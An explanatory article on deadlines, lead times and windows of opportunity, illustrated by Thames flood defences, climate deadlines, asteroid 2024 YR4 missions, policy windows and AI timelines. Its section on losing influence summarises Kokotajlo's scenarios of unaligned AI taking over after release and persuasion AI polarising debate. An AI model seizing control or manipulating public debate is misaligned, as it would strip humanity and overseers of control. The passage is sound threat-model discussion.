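# Deadlines and windows of opportunity in reducing long-term risks

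## What it means for a chance to act to have a deadline

Some measures against a future danger take years to work, so they help only if somebody starts them early enough. For example, a city might expect a severe flood in ten years and need eight years to build a barrier across the river. It can start building at any time in the next two years. If it starts in year three, the flood arrives before the barrier is ready.

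Year ten is the *event date*, when the feared (or, in other cases, hoped-for) event happens. The eight years of building are the *lead time*, the time a plan needs from its start to its effect. Subtracting eight from ten gives year two as the barrier's *deadline*, the last date on which the city can start this plan and still get a worthwhile effect. The city also has other plans with other lead times.

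| Plan | Lead time | Deadline | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier across the river | 8 years | Year 2 | Homes and people |
| Higher walls along the banks | 3 years | Year 7 | Most homes, and people |
| Sirens, shelters and escape routes | 1 year | Year 9 | People only |

A *window* is the period in which at least one plan for a given goal can still have a worthwhile effect. A deadline applies to a single plan, so the window can continue after one plan's deadline has passed. If the goal is to keep homes dry, the window lasts until year seven, five years after the barrier's deadline. If the goal is to keep people alive, it lasts until year nine.

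A group's *point of no return* is the date after which no plan would let it change the outcome much. Campaigners who can influence only the city's ten-year budget reach theirs on the day the council votes on it, even if the council could act for years afterwards.

### Deadlines in practice

London has a deadline of this kind. The Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates across the river, is part of a system of defences that protects more than 1.4 million people and £321 billion of property, according to the BBC's *Thames flood defences must be raised sooner, says Environment Agency*. Under the timetable in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, an upgraded barrier, a new one or some other option has to be working by 2070. The Agency, which manages flood risk in England, now intends to choose among the options by 2040 instead of in 2050, to leave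 enough time for planning and approval before construction begins. It also now allows 10 to 15 years, instead of 5, for planning the defences downstream of the barrier.

The date of the event that sets a deadline can also change. The Agency expects the present barrier to do its job until 2070, four decades longer than planners originally thought, because of better maintenance and revised predictions of sea level, according to PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*. The event need not be a flood, so someone has to define it before anyone can work back from it to a deadline. For the defences upstream of the barrier, *APSP Fact sheet 4 Options Thresholds* (2021) uses an average of 50 barrier closures a year as the threshold, because more closures would leave too little room for maintenance. Operators closed the barrier 50 times in the stormy winter of 2013/14, but one winter's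 count does not show that the yearly average has reached 50.

Extra money does not always shorten a lead time. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord noted that some work has to go through a long series of stages in order, just as builders cannot put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth. He thought deep research might have the same structure, which would be a reason to start some of it early, but he was less certain of this effect than of any other he discussed.

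In climate policy, different plans for the same goal can have very different deadlines. *The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018) estimates the latest year in which governments could start cutting emissions strongly and still have a 67% chance of meeting the Paris Agreement's limits of 1.5°C or 2°C of warming. If renewable sources take over a further 2% of all energy use each year, governments have to start before 2035 to keep warming in 2100 below 2°C. At 5% a year, the deadline is ten years later, according to the European Geosciences Union's press release on the study, *Deadline for climate action* (2018). For 1.5°C, the deadline was 2027 at the faster pace and had already passed at the slower pace when the study came out. Even the slower pace is demanding, given that renewables had taken more than two decades to grow from almost nothing to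 3.6% of energy use in 2017. These deadlines therefore hold only for governments that can carry out the plan at the stated pace.

The study's term for each of these dates is "point of no return". Here they are called deadlines, because each applies to one plan. The window closes when even the most extreme plan would fail, since no other plan in the study could then succeed. According to the European Geosciences Union's *The point of no return* (2018), which explains the study's main plots, that plan is a complete and instant stop to all emissions.

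The figures date from 2018 and the climate has warmed since. *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023) describes passing 1.5°C as difficult to avoid, even with a very rapid end to emissions. In its 1.5°C scenario, warming peaks at 1.6°C and carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero around 2054. The deadline a government faces therefore depends on how its goal is worded. The window for never exceeding 1.5°C may be almost closed, while the window for a small, temporary excess remains open.

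### Hard and soft deadlines

The flood barrier has a *hard* deadline, after which the chance of success drops to zero. Suppose a finished barrier has a 90% chance of holding back the flood. The city has that chance whether it starts building today or at the end of year two. If it starts a month after that, the chance is zero, because water runs through the gap in an unfinished barrier.

Suppose instead that workers can raise an earth bank by 10 centimetres a year, and each 10 centimetres saves 500 homes. Work that starts today saves 5,000 homes by year ten, work that starts in year four saves 3,000, and work that starts in year nine saves 500. Each year of delay reduces the number saved by 500, so no date stands out. This is a *soft* deadline, because the effect shrinks gradually and the deadline gets a date only when somebody decides how small an effect is too small to bother with. A city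 that wants to save at least 2,000 homes must start by year six, while a city content with 500 has until year nine.

Many deadlines that people quote as hard are chosen points in a gradual decline. The chance of staying below 2°C falls gradually as the start of strong emissions cuts is delayed, and Aengenheyster and colleagues arrived at 2035 by calculating when it falls to 67%. A government willing to accept an even chance would have a later deadline, and a more cautious one would have an earlier deadline. Starting in 2036 would still be worthwhile. Henk Dijkstra, who co-wrote the study, said he hoped a deadline would stimulate a sense of urgency among politicians, and perhaps it does. But once the date has passed, it can also lead people to believe that there is nothing left to do.

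Acting after a soft deadline can still do considerable good. *AIRCC-Clim* (2021), which presents a tool for regional climate projections, compares three futures: deep emission cuts on time, the same cuts ten years late, and a path that researchers commonly use to represent governments' existing commitments. The ten-year delay raises the risks a good deal. But with late cuts, the probability of passing 2.5°C of warming in 2100 is about the same as it would be by 2050 under the existing commitments. On this measure, late cuts still delay the danger by half a century.

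### Why timing matters for long-term risks

A city that misses a deadline to prepare for a flood can usually rebuild and have a chance to do better next time, even if the damage is severe. People who study humanity's long-term prospects worry most about losses that nobody can repair later.

The central term is *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, lists four ways this could happen: humanity may die out, stagnate permanently, reach its full technological powers in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach them in good order and then ruin everything. He borrows an argument from Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars is much greater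 than the difference between peace and the lesser war, because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and only the total war ends all the history that could have followed. The argument assumes, as Bostrom states, that a life counts the same whenever it is lived. Philosophers also disagree about the definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks, among other things, whether it should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value.

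Extinction also rules out trial and error because, as the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* points out, nobody survives it to learn from it. Engineers improved flood defences after floods, but the first plan that people start in time to prevent extinction has to work.

*Lock-in* is a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the long-run effects of AI, recommends a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world locks in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty about its long-run form before that time and much less afterwards. An example would be a world government that used AI to enforce one constitution indefinitely. The essay's central cases include rulers who could change course but never will, so lock-in does not require that change be impossible. The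 essay also argues that fast technological change could move the world quite suddenly from an open future to one whose course seems clear. Lock-in would end the chance to bring about a different future, as extinction would, even though people would still be alive.

Much of the recent discussion of deadlines concerns *transformative AI*, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation dramatically. Definitions of the threshold vary. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord uses the term for AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with humanity's, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A person's *AI timelines* are a probability distribution over when AI of a stated capability will arrive. Ord's median is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it will arrive in 3 to 100 years. He also quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median is 2030 for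 AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Because the arrival date is so uncertain, a deadline based on it is also a matter of probabilities. *The date of AI Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argued that people who plan careers around AI risk should look to their own point of no return, which may come years before any AI is in charge, so the arrival of powerful AI does not mark the end of the window.

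Some long-term risks have no particular date. The chance of an asteroid impact is spread roughly evenly over time, as the EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* notes, whereas the larger effects of climate change are further off. The same overview gives a reason to focus on the earliest risks, because only people alive now can act on them, while later generations can deal with later risks.

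### Giving up too early and persisting too long

People who do not know whether their window has closed might give up while action could still work, or persist after it no longer can.

The flood example shows what each error costs. It is year three, and the city has not started the barrier. The flood would do £1 billion of damage. Higher walls would cost £100 million and have a 60% chance of preventing that damage, so their expected net benefit is £500 million. One council hears that it is too late for the barrier, concludes that it is too late to do anything, and forgoes that £500 million. Another council won't accept that it is too late for the barrier. It spends £400 million on one that cannot be ready before year eleven and has no money left for walls, so it forgoes the same £500 million and also loses the £400 million it spent.

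The first council mistook one plan's deadline for the closing of the window, and the second took the open window as a sign that its favourite plan could still work. If no walls were possible, giving up would lose nothing and persisting would waste only £400 million. Even when human survival is at stake, persisting is always the safer mistake only if nothing else is worth trying. If another plan could still work against the same danger, spending effort on one that no longer can may lose as much as giving up.

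Psychologists have studied the same choice on a small scale. *Self-Regulatory Responses to Unattainable Goals* reports an experiment with a goal that participants could not reach, and distinguishes between "futile persistence", letting go, and letting go while taking up another goal. Of the 79 participants in one comparison, 54 judged the goal unattainable in the first half of the trial and 25 only later. A task that lasts minutes is weak evidence of how governments or research fields behave over decades, but the difference between the last two responses matters there too. In the flood case, abandoning the barrier helps only if the walls are then built. *You have to let go sometimes*, a review of research on giving up goals, adds the main difficulty. It is sensible to drop a goal that is certainly out of reach, but people often cannot tell whether it is.

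People also give up too early when they mistake a warning level for a point of no return. *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008) distinguishes a tipping level, the amount of extra heating that will produce a particular consequence if it lasts long enough, from a point of no return, the climate state beyond which the consequence is inevitable even if the heating falls. Oceans and ice sheets respond slowly, so the world can exceed a tipping level for a time and still avoid the consequence, which makes news that the level has been passed a reason to act quickly.

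Ord describes a milder case from his own work. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared that advanced AI might come too soon for it to matter, but the book had time to bring people into the field. He later thought it was too late for another book, but now believes he gave that argument too much weight. A book needs about five years from plan to effect, and he sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a new book would keep roughly 80% of its expected value. If someone instead put that chance at 4 in 5, they would expect the book to keep only 20% of its value and would have good reason to look for a plan that would take effect sooner.

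## Working out what closes a window and when

The flood example gave each plan's lead time as a single number, but in practice a lead time has several stages, and a planner has to count back through all of them. To do this, the planner needs a clear goal, a list of the plans that might achieve it, and some idea of what would make each plan fail.

Suppose a region expects its rivers to stop meeting its water needs in 2040 and wants to keep every home supplied. It could build a reservoir, fix its leaking pipes or desalinate seawater.

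The reservoir has to be full by 2040. It takes three years to fill, so builders must finish the dam by 2037. They need six years for that, so they must start by 2031. Before they can start, the region has to choose a valley, hold a public inquiry and find the money, which takes four years. It therefore has to begin by 2027:

last start = 2040 − 3 (to take effect) − 6 (to build) − 4 (to decide) = 2027

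People who leave out a stage get a date that is much too late. An engineer who counts only the building work would say the region can wait until 2034. If it waited until then and spent four years deciding, the reservoir would not be full until 2047.

### How errors move the date

Each year by which a planner misjudges a stage moves the deadline by a year.

| What happens | Last start |
|---|---|
| Everything goes as expected | 2027 |
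| The shortage begins in 2036 | 2023 |
| The reservoir takes 5 years to fill | 2025 |
| The dam takes 9 years to build | 2024 |
| The region decides in 2 years | 2029 |
| Filling, building and deciding each take a quarter longer | 2023 |

Small errors can add up. In the bottom row, no stage overruns by more than eighteen months, but the deadline moves by more than three years. Overruns can also share a cause, such as a shortage of engineers that delays both the inquiry and the dam.

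This deadline is soft. If the region misses it slightly and begins in 2028, the reservoir will still be about two-thirds full when the shortage starts. The region can also move the latest start to 2029 by having engineers do two years of work on the dam during the inquiry, but it will lose the money spent on that work if the inquiry rejects the valley.

Something other than the event may stop a plan from working. Suppose a developer will start building houses in the valley in 2029 unless the region has claimed the land by then. The water shortage still begins in 2040, but the region now has to finish deciding by 2029 and so begin by 2025. For each plan, the planner has to find the earliest thing that would make it fail and count back through the stages that must be complete by that date.

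### Physical limits and asteroid 2024 YR4

Physical limits can give unusually exact dates. Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, on 27 December 2024, and for a few weeks it seemed to have a chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. That chance peaked at about 3% in February 2025, and within days further observations ruled out an impact with the Earth. But by May the chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon had risen to about 4%.

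An impact on the Moon could have endangered satellites. Wiegert, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta*, estimated that it would leave a crater about a kilometre wide and throw up to 100,000 tonnes of rock into space. They estimated an overall chance of about 1% that the asteroid would hit a spot from which more than a tenth of this material would reach the Earth within days. Satellites might then take as many hits from small particles as they normally would in several years or even a decade.

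*Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what space agencies could do about the asteroid. A spacecraft could deflect it, pushing it hard enough to make it miss but gently enough to keep it in one piece. Or the spacecraft could disrupt it, breaking it into small, widely scattered fragments by crashing into it or setting off a nuclear device nearby.

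Deflection gets harder as the impact approaches. In the team's worst case, a spacecraft would have to change the asteroid's speed by 0.22 centimetres per second in November 2028, when it is closest to the Sun. Fifty days before the impact, the change would have to be 310 centimetres per second, about 1,400 times as much. By the team's rule of thumb, a change above about 0.34 centimetres per second might break up an asteroid of the median estimated mass, so in the worst case deflection would stop being safe in early 2029. If the asteroid were heading for the edge of the Moon, a much smaller push would do, and deflection could remain possible until the middle of 2031.

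A spacecraft meant to deflect the asteroid by hitting it would have to launch by July 2028. After October of that year, deflecting it would take dozens of spacecraft. The highest plausible estimate of the asteroid's mass was 14 times the lowest, and a push strong enough to deflect a heavy asteroid could shatter a light one. The team concluded that another spacecraft would have to inspect the asteroid first. When they were writing, in August 2025, there was not enough time to inspect it and then design and build an impactor for 2028. Planners can easily forget to allow time for finding out what a plan requires.

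The team's launch dates and building times allow the same subtraction as for the reservoir:

| Mission | Launch | Building time | Last start of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deflection | Late 2028 | At least 5 years | Late 2023 |
| Flyby to inspect the asteroid | December 2028 | 3 years | December 2025 |
| Disruption by impact | April 2030 | 4.5 years | October 2025 |
| Disruption by impact, backup launch | April 2032 | 4.5 years | October 2027 |

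If the spacecraft were built at a normal pace, the deadline for nuclear deflection passed about a year before anyone saw the asteroid. Disruption had a later deadline because it needs less precision and can happen much closer to the event. The backup mission would reach the asteroid in September 2032, leaving more than three months for the fragments to disperse.

Using an existing spacecraft removes most of the building time. Barbee and colleagues found that NASA could divert OSIRIS-APEX, a probe on its way to the asteroid Apophis, as late as June 2027 and still fly past 2024 YR4 in November 2028. The probe would have to give up its planned stay at Apophis.

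None of these dates includes time to decide. *2019 PDC Mitigation Mission Options* (Barbee, Chodas and colleagues, 2019) describes a fictional asteroid emergency in which nuclear devices were not launched because a widespread controversy wasn't resolved in time. The scenario isn't evidence of how long real governments would argue, but it shows how an argument can cause them to miss a deadline that engineers could have met.

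Asteroid planners also have a useful way of describing a deadline that is close or has just passed. NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS) prepared a handout, *Space Mission Options*, for a later exercise with a fictional impact in 2038. The handout marks a mission green if engineers could build it on a standard schedule, yellow if they would have to build it about a year faster, and red if they would have to build it more than two years faster. A government can then see how much it would have to speed up, which is more helpful than hearing only that it is too late.

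Most astronomers assumed that nobody would see 2024 YR4 again until 2028, according to the European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. But a team found two brief opportunities in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might detect it. Barbee and colleagues had expected a detection to raise or lower the probability of a lunar impact without settling whether one would happen. Instead, the observations settled it, and NASA (2026) announced on 5 March that the asteroid would pass about 21,200 kilometres above the Moon's surface. The observations also ruled out a collision with the Earth for the next hundred years, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026).

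Archived images from 2016 may also have contained an answer. Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, reported that the images may show the asteroid. If they do, they too rule out the impact.

The asteroid's orbit did not change in 2026, so the launch dates are as correct as they were before. They were dates for preventing an impact that had a 4% chance of happening. But by the time Webb's observations settled whether the asteroid would hit the Moon, two of the starting dates in the table, October and December 2025, had already passed. If the observations had shown that it would hit, space agencies would have had to build faster than normal or rely on later launches.

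### Entrenchment and rivals

A technology can become too widespread to change. Suppose a country has built 100 kilometres of railway track in a width it will later regret. The network doubles in length every five years, and the government can afford to convert at most 1,600 kilometres. The network reaches that length after four doublings, so the government has to begin converting it within twenty years. This deadline depends on what the government can afford, and a richer one would have longer. People often learn what is wrong with a technology only after it has spread this far, a difficulty known as the Collingridge dilemma.

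Rivals can end a plan by acting first, as the housing developer does in the reservoir example. The planner then has to count back from the rival's move, which is harder to date than an asteroid's approach because rivals may hide their schedules and may speed up if they notice someone trying to act before them. But people can sometimes negotiate with a rival. If the region persuades the developer to wait two years, it gains two years for its inquiry.

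### Political attention

The time needed for a decision depends partly on whether politicians are paying attention. The political scientist John Kingdon studied policymaking in the US federal government and argued in 1984 that major changes happen during brief *policy windows*. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that three things have to coincide. Policymakers must be paying attention to a problem, somebody must have a workable solution, and policymakers must have both a motive and an opportunity to adopt it. Kingdon called these separate "streams" because they can develop independently and in any order.

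A policy window is a narrower kind of window than those discussed so far. It is a chance to get a decision made, and it can close while there is still plenty of time to build.

Attention can move to a new problem very quickly, but a solution usually takes much longer to develop. Specialists have to show that it is technically feasible, bring down its cost and make it acceptable to one another, the public and politicians. If they start only when the problem is in the news, attention will probably have moved on before they finish. Kingdon found that successful advocates prepare a solution in advance and wait for a problem they can attach it to. Most policy windows close before anyone uses them. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) likewise notes that one result of managing an agenda badly is that policy windows close before workable solutions have enough evidence behind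 them.

Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a guide for campaigners, summarises Kingdon's reasons why policy windows close. The problem may appear to have been solved, or people may decide the effort is making no progress. The crisis may pass, an important official may leave, or the advocates may fail to agree on a single proposal. Campaigners can work towards agreement in advance, but they have little control over when a crisis passes.

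Kingdon compared a policy window to a spacecraft's launch window, according to a 2008 article by Brunner that Hudson quotes in *Policy Windows*. If the crew misses it, the launch has to wait until the alignment is right again. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because astronomers can calculate when the next launch window will open, but political attention follows no such timetable and may not return at all.

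Some policy windows are predictable, however, and planners can include these in the backward count. In the reservoir example, the region must decide by 2031. Suppose that only a newly elected council will take on such a large project, and that elections fall in 2028 and 2032. The 2032 election is too late, so the planners have to be ready in 2028. If they need two years to prepare a proposal, they must begin in 2026, a year earlier than the simple count suggested.

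Kingdon's theory is popular but not precise enough to predict dates. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 studies that applied it between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries. In a later article, Cairney complains that most scholars describe the theory superficially and that the flexibility of its metaphor is a weakness. A theory that can fit almost any past decision is little help in forecasting the next one. The advice to have a solution ready holds without such a forecast, provided that attention comes and goes faster than people can design a good policy.

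### Losing influence before the event

People can lose their influence over an outcome years before it happens, so Kokotajlo wants those who work on AI risk to plan around their own point of no return. He agrees with the common advice that, if powerful AI will arrive soon, it is a bad idea to choose a career plan that takes many years to produce results, because AI may have taken over by then. But he thinks people are wrong to count back from the day when AI systems are firmly in political control of the world, and he gives three examples of how the point of no return could come earlier.

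In one scenario, a developer has built an AI with superhuman abilities but has not yet released it. Nobody knows how to *align* it, which means making sure it pursues the goals its developers intend. Rival developers will soon have similar systems, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. They will release their systems, and nobody will be able to oppose these except with another unaligned AI. The systems might still take years to conquer the world, but nobody could prevent it once they were released.

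Entrenchment could have the same result without any superhuman AI. In this scenario, many weaker systems spread through the economy, and their abilities improve much faster than the methods for making them safe. The systems earn so much money that there is too much political opposition to slowing their development or keeping them out of positions of power. People worried about the risk then wish they had done more research earlier or built a political movement while the opposition was weaker.

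In the remaining example, AI is not very capable except at persuasion. Persuasion tools make public debate so partisan that there is no hope of getting governments or AI developers to take the risk seriously. The people working on the risk might also fall out with each other or become worse at finding the truth. In the reservoir example, this would be like the decision taking forever instead of four years, so the speed of construction would no longer matter.

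Each example implies a different deadline. If the problem is rivals, someone has to persuade the other developers before they can build their own systems; if it is entrenchment, a political movement has to become strong enough to restrain the industry before the industry grows too powerful. Kokotajlo presents these as illustrations and gives no probabilities. They make a good case that the point of no return could come before a takeover, but they don't establish how long before.

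He later added that a nuclear war or a pandemic, like AI, could end people's influence, and that somebody deciding whether to go to graduate school should take all three into account. This makes a slow plan look somewhat worse than it does on AI timelines alone.

### If influence drains away gradually

Kokotajlo acknowledges that influence might disappear over several years and that the loss may have begun long ago. A critic commenting on the essay thinks this deserves much more than a brief acknowledgement. In the critic's view, a takeover would happen on a definite date, but a point of no return exists only relative to the means people have of intervening.

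The critic's example is a ball dropped from a great height. Its speed increases by 9.8 metres per second every second. A net that can stop it at speeds up to 19.6 metres per second works for the first two seconds, and a net that can stop it at twice that speed works for the first four. The deadline for stopping the ball therefore depends on which net is available, so nobody can work out the deadline first and use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

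The critic also doubts that real influence ends at any identifiable moment. People may have lost some of it when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside his other work to focus on alignment. Someone who is pessimistic about AI and expects it soon should conclude that most of the loss has already happened.

Kokotajlo replied that his definition already refers to a particular group of people, and that he measures the loss from the influence they have now. Even if they had much more influence five years ago, the point of no return will come only when they have lost most of what they have now.

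His reply works for choosing between plans. Suppose a person can take a job that has its effect in two years or train for one that has its effect in eight, and that the influence of people in this field falls by 15% a year. People in the field will have about 72% of their present influence after two years and 27% after eight. The slow route is then better only if it would achieve more than about 2.7 times as much as the fast one at today's level of influence. How much influence these people had in the past doesn't matter, because both percentages are relative to today.

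If all influence ended suddenly in year five, the eight-year route would achieve nothing, however good it was. If influence declines gradually, there is still reason to be wary of slow plans, but a slow plan can be the better choice if its effect is large enough. How large depends heavily on the rate of decline. At 5% a year instead of 15%, the slow route would need to achieve only about 1.4 times as much as the fast one.

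The advice depends on influence falling. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that people today are trying to shape outcomes they cannot see, and that later they will know more and may be able to do more. If they gain more from that knowledge than they lose in opportunity, waiting or training for longer makes them more effective, at least for a while. Kokotajlo's examples give reasons to expect people to lose influence eventually, but they do not show that influence falls every year until then.

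People working on AI risk can't all plan around a single date, because the deadline depends on the plan. For instance, if AI spreads through the economy, it might become very hard to pass a law that slows its development, even though researchers could still make existing systems safer. Someone seeking such a law and someone doing that research would then have different deadlines, even if they agreed about when powerful AI would arrive.

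## Planning when the deadline is uncertain

In the flood example, the city knew that the flood would come in year ten. Suppose instead it knows only that the flood is equally likely to come in any year from six to fifteen. The barrier still takes eight years to build. If the city starts today, the barrier will be ready for a flood in year eight or later, so it has an 80% chance of being in time. If the city starts two years from now, the barrier will be ready only for a flood in year ten or later, and the chance falls to 60%.

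Each year of waiting lowers the chance of finishing in time by ten percentage points. A planner who replaced the range with its middle, roughly year ten, would miss this and think the city could wait two years without reducing that chance. The deadline would be hard if anyone knew when it was, but because nobody does, the expected benefit of starting declines gradually, as it does with a soft deadline. The city therefore has to decide how large a chance of finishing too late it will accept.

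### The value of a plan that may finish too late

The *survival probability*, S(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. Suppose a plan is worth V if it pays off, which takes d years, and is worth nothing if the event happens first. Then:

expected value = V × S(d)

In Ord's estimate for a new book, d is five years and S(5) is 0.8, so the book keeps 80% of its value.

A loss of 20% is often too small to change a decision, because a person's best option may be several times better than the second best. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview by Robert Wiblin (2026), argues that a five-year project can lose half its expected value and still be the better choice if it would otherwise achieve ten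 times as much as the alternative.

Some plans keep part of their value after the event. If a fraction r survives, the formula becomes:

expected value = V × [S(d) + r × (1 − S(d))]

If people would still find a quarter of the book useful after transformative AI arrived, r would be 0.25 and the book would keep 85% of its value instead of 80%. Planners have to estimate r separately for each plan. A book about how to share the wealth that AI creates might keep most of its value after that point, while a method for testing AI systems before anyone releases the first dangerous one might keep none.

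Both formulas assume that V doesn't depend on when the event comes, which is sometimes wrong. Ord's example is the US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. They may hold China back if transformative AI arrives soon. But by 2035 China would have had 13 years to build up its own chip industry, and the restrictions might have helped it get ahead. To value a policy like this, a planner has to estimate its effect for each possible date and weight each estimate by the probability of that date.

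The formulas also assume that the plan does not change the date. A successful campaign to slow down AI development would raise S, which would make other people's slow plans more valuable.

### Choosing between a fast plan and a slow one

Suppose one plan is worth 1 and pays off after one year, and another is worth 3 and pays off after seven. The simplest assumption is that the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that the event happens given that it has not happened yet, is constant. If the rate is h per year, S(t) = e^(−ht), and the slow plan is better when:

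3e^(−7h) > e^(−h), which means h < ln(3) / 6 ≈ 0.18

The slow plan therefore wins if the hazard rate is below about 18% a year. (That is equivalent to a chance of about 17% in any one year, because the rate applies continuously to a shrinking probability of survival.)

| Hazard rate per year | Fast plan | Slow plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 2.11 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.49 |
| 18% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 25% | 0.78 | 0.52 |

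Ord's 1 in 5 chance over five years is equivalent to a constant rate of about 4.5% a year. At that rate, the slow plan is worth more than twice as much as the fast one. A longer lead time makes the slow plan harder to justify. If it takes ten years instead of seven, it is the better choice only if the rate is below about 12% a year.

The comparison also works without a constant hazard rate. The slow plan is better whenever S(7) is more than a third of S(1), meaning that if the event has not happened by the end of the first year, there is more than a 1 in 3 chance that it will not happen in the following six years either. The chance of the event in the first year does not affect the choice, because an event that early would ruin both plans. An even chance of disaster within the first year is therefore not, by itself, a reason to choose the fast plan.

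Slow plans do even better if some of their value survives the event. If a third of the slow plan's value survives, the plan is worth at least 1 at any hazard rate, which is the most the fast plan can be worth.

In practice the hazard rate may rise over time, as a person's risk of dying does with age, or it may fall. Ord had suggested that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, have a constant chance of failing per minute throughout a task. He had to revise this assumption after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the chance falls as the task goes on, for every model in the data.

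The shape of the probability distribution for a deadline can matter as much as its average. In each row of the next table, the event has a 50% chance of happening within five years.

| Hazard rate | S(1) | S(7) | Fast plan | Slow plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 73% | 44% | 0.73 | 1.32 |
| Constant | 87% | 38% | 0.87 | 1.14 |
| Rising | 97% | 26% | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The rows use the formula S(t) = 2^(−(t/5)^k), with k equal to 0.5, 1 and 2. Three people who agree that the median date is five years away could therefore all reason correctly and still disagree about which plan to choose.

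### The case for broad timelines

Ord thinks nearly everyone should have a broad distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. One reason is that well-informed people disagree by decades. Anyone confident in a narrow range must believe that equally capable people who favour other dates are almost certainly wrong, which Ord thinks is unreasonable.

He also points out that the experts' own distributions are broad. As of March 2026, Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting advanced AI soon, thought 2028 was the single most likely year for AI to match the top human experts, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. In a set of leading estimates that the research group Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

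A single year leaves out all this, and people often misread it. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI becomes superhuman in the year they then considered most likely. They afterwards added a note that their median estimates were somewhat later. To explain a distribution to people who don't think in probabilities, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI of this kind before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040.

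Ord's figures show that a broad distribution need not have a constant hazard rate. They imply an average rate of about 3.5% a year for the first three years, nearly 7% a year between 2031 and 2038, and less than 2% a year after that.

A commenter on Ord's essay accepted that timelines should be broad but doubted that this changes much. The commenter gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Giving more weight to other experts would move the median later, but it would also raise the chance of very early dates. This is a fair objection. For a five-year project the important number is S(5), and a broad distribution can put 20% of its probability in the first five years or 50%. The argument from disagreement rules out great confidence in any date, but a planner still has to estimate how much probability falls before the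 plan would pay off. (Whether early scenarios deserve more effort than their probability suggests is a separate question.)

Ord also warns people, mainly in governments, against picking whichever date suits them from the range that experts find credible. He compares a minister who does this to the mayor of a town beside a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year. Experts would agree that the volcano may well not erupt next year, but the mayor cannot act as if it won't. In Wiblin's interview, Ord considers a case where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan now, because one year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava. It should also start on the earthworks, so that it doesn't waste the time if the eruption comes late.

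He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to resolve. He thinks it is very unlikely to do so until transformative AI is almost here, when there will be time only for hasty and blunt responses. Whether waiting makes sense depends on the event. Astronomers knew roughly when they could next observe the asteroid 2024 YR4, but nobody knows when comparable evidence about AI will arrive. A government that decides to wait for certainty should therefore be able to say what observation it is waiting for, when it expects it, and which plans would still be possible afterwards.

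### When a date passes quietly

As time passes without the event, a planner should rule out past dates and scale up the probabilities of the rest so that they again add up to 100%. Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, which makes this easy to show. The first column of figures is the forecast in March 2026, and the others show how it would change if time passed without the event and the planner learned nothing else.

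| When the AI arrives | March 2026 | If the current term passes | If the next term passes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current term | 28% | | |
| Next term | 35% | 49% | |
| The term after that | 13% | 18% | 35% |
| Later | 24% | 33% | 65% |

If the current term passes without the event, the probability for the next term rises from 35% to about 49%, because 35 is about 49% of the remaining 72 percentage points. The expected date is now later, but the event is more likely to happen in the next four years than it seemed in March. People who hear only that the expected date is later may relax, even though they have more reason to hurry.

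The chance does not keep rising indefinitely. If the next term also passes without the event, the chance for the term after it is 35%, down from 49%. When the distribution is broad, a long enough period without the event becomes evidence that it is far off.

Suppose one forecaster believes the hazard rate is 20% a year, another believes it is 3%, and a planner starts by trusting them equally. The planner's estimate is then 11.5%. Five quiet years in a row had only a 37% chance of happening if the first forecaster was right, compared with 86% if the second was. After those five years, the planner should therefore reduce the first forecaster's weight to about 30%, which lowers the combined estimate to about 8%.

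Quiet years can also leave people less certain about the date. According to a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, another year of data should usually reduce the uncertainty, but slower progress than expected can increase it by spreading the remaining probability over more years.

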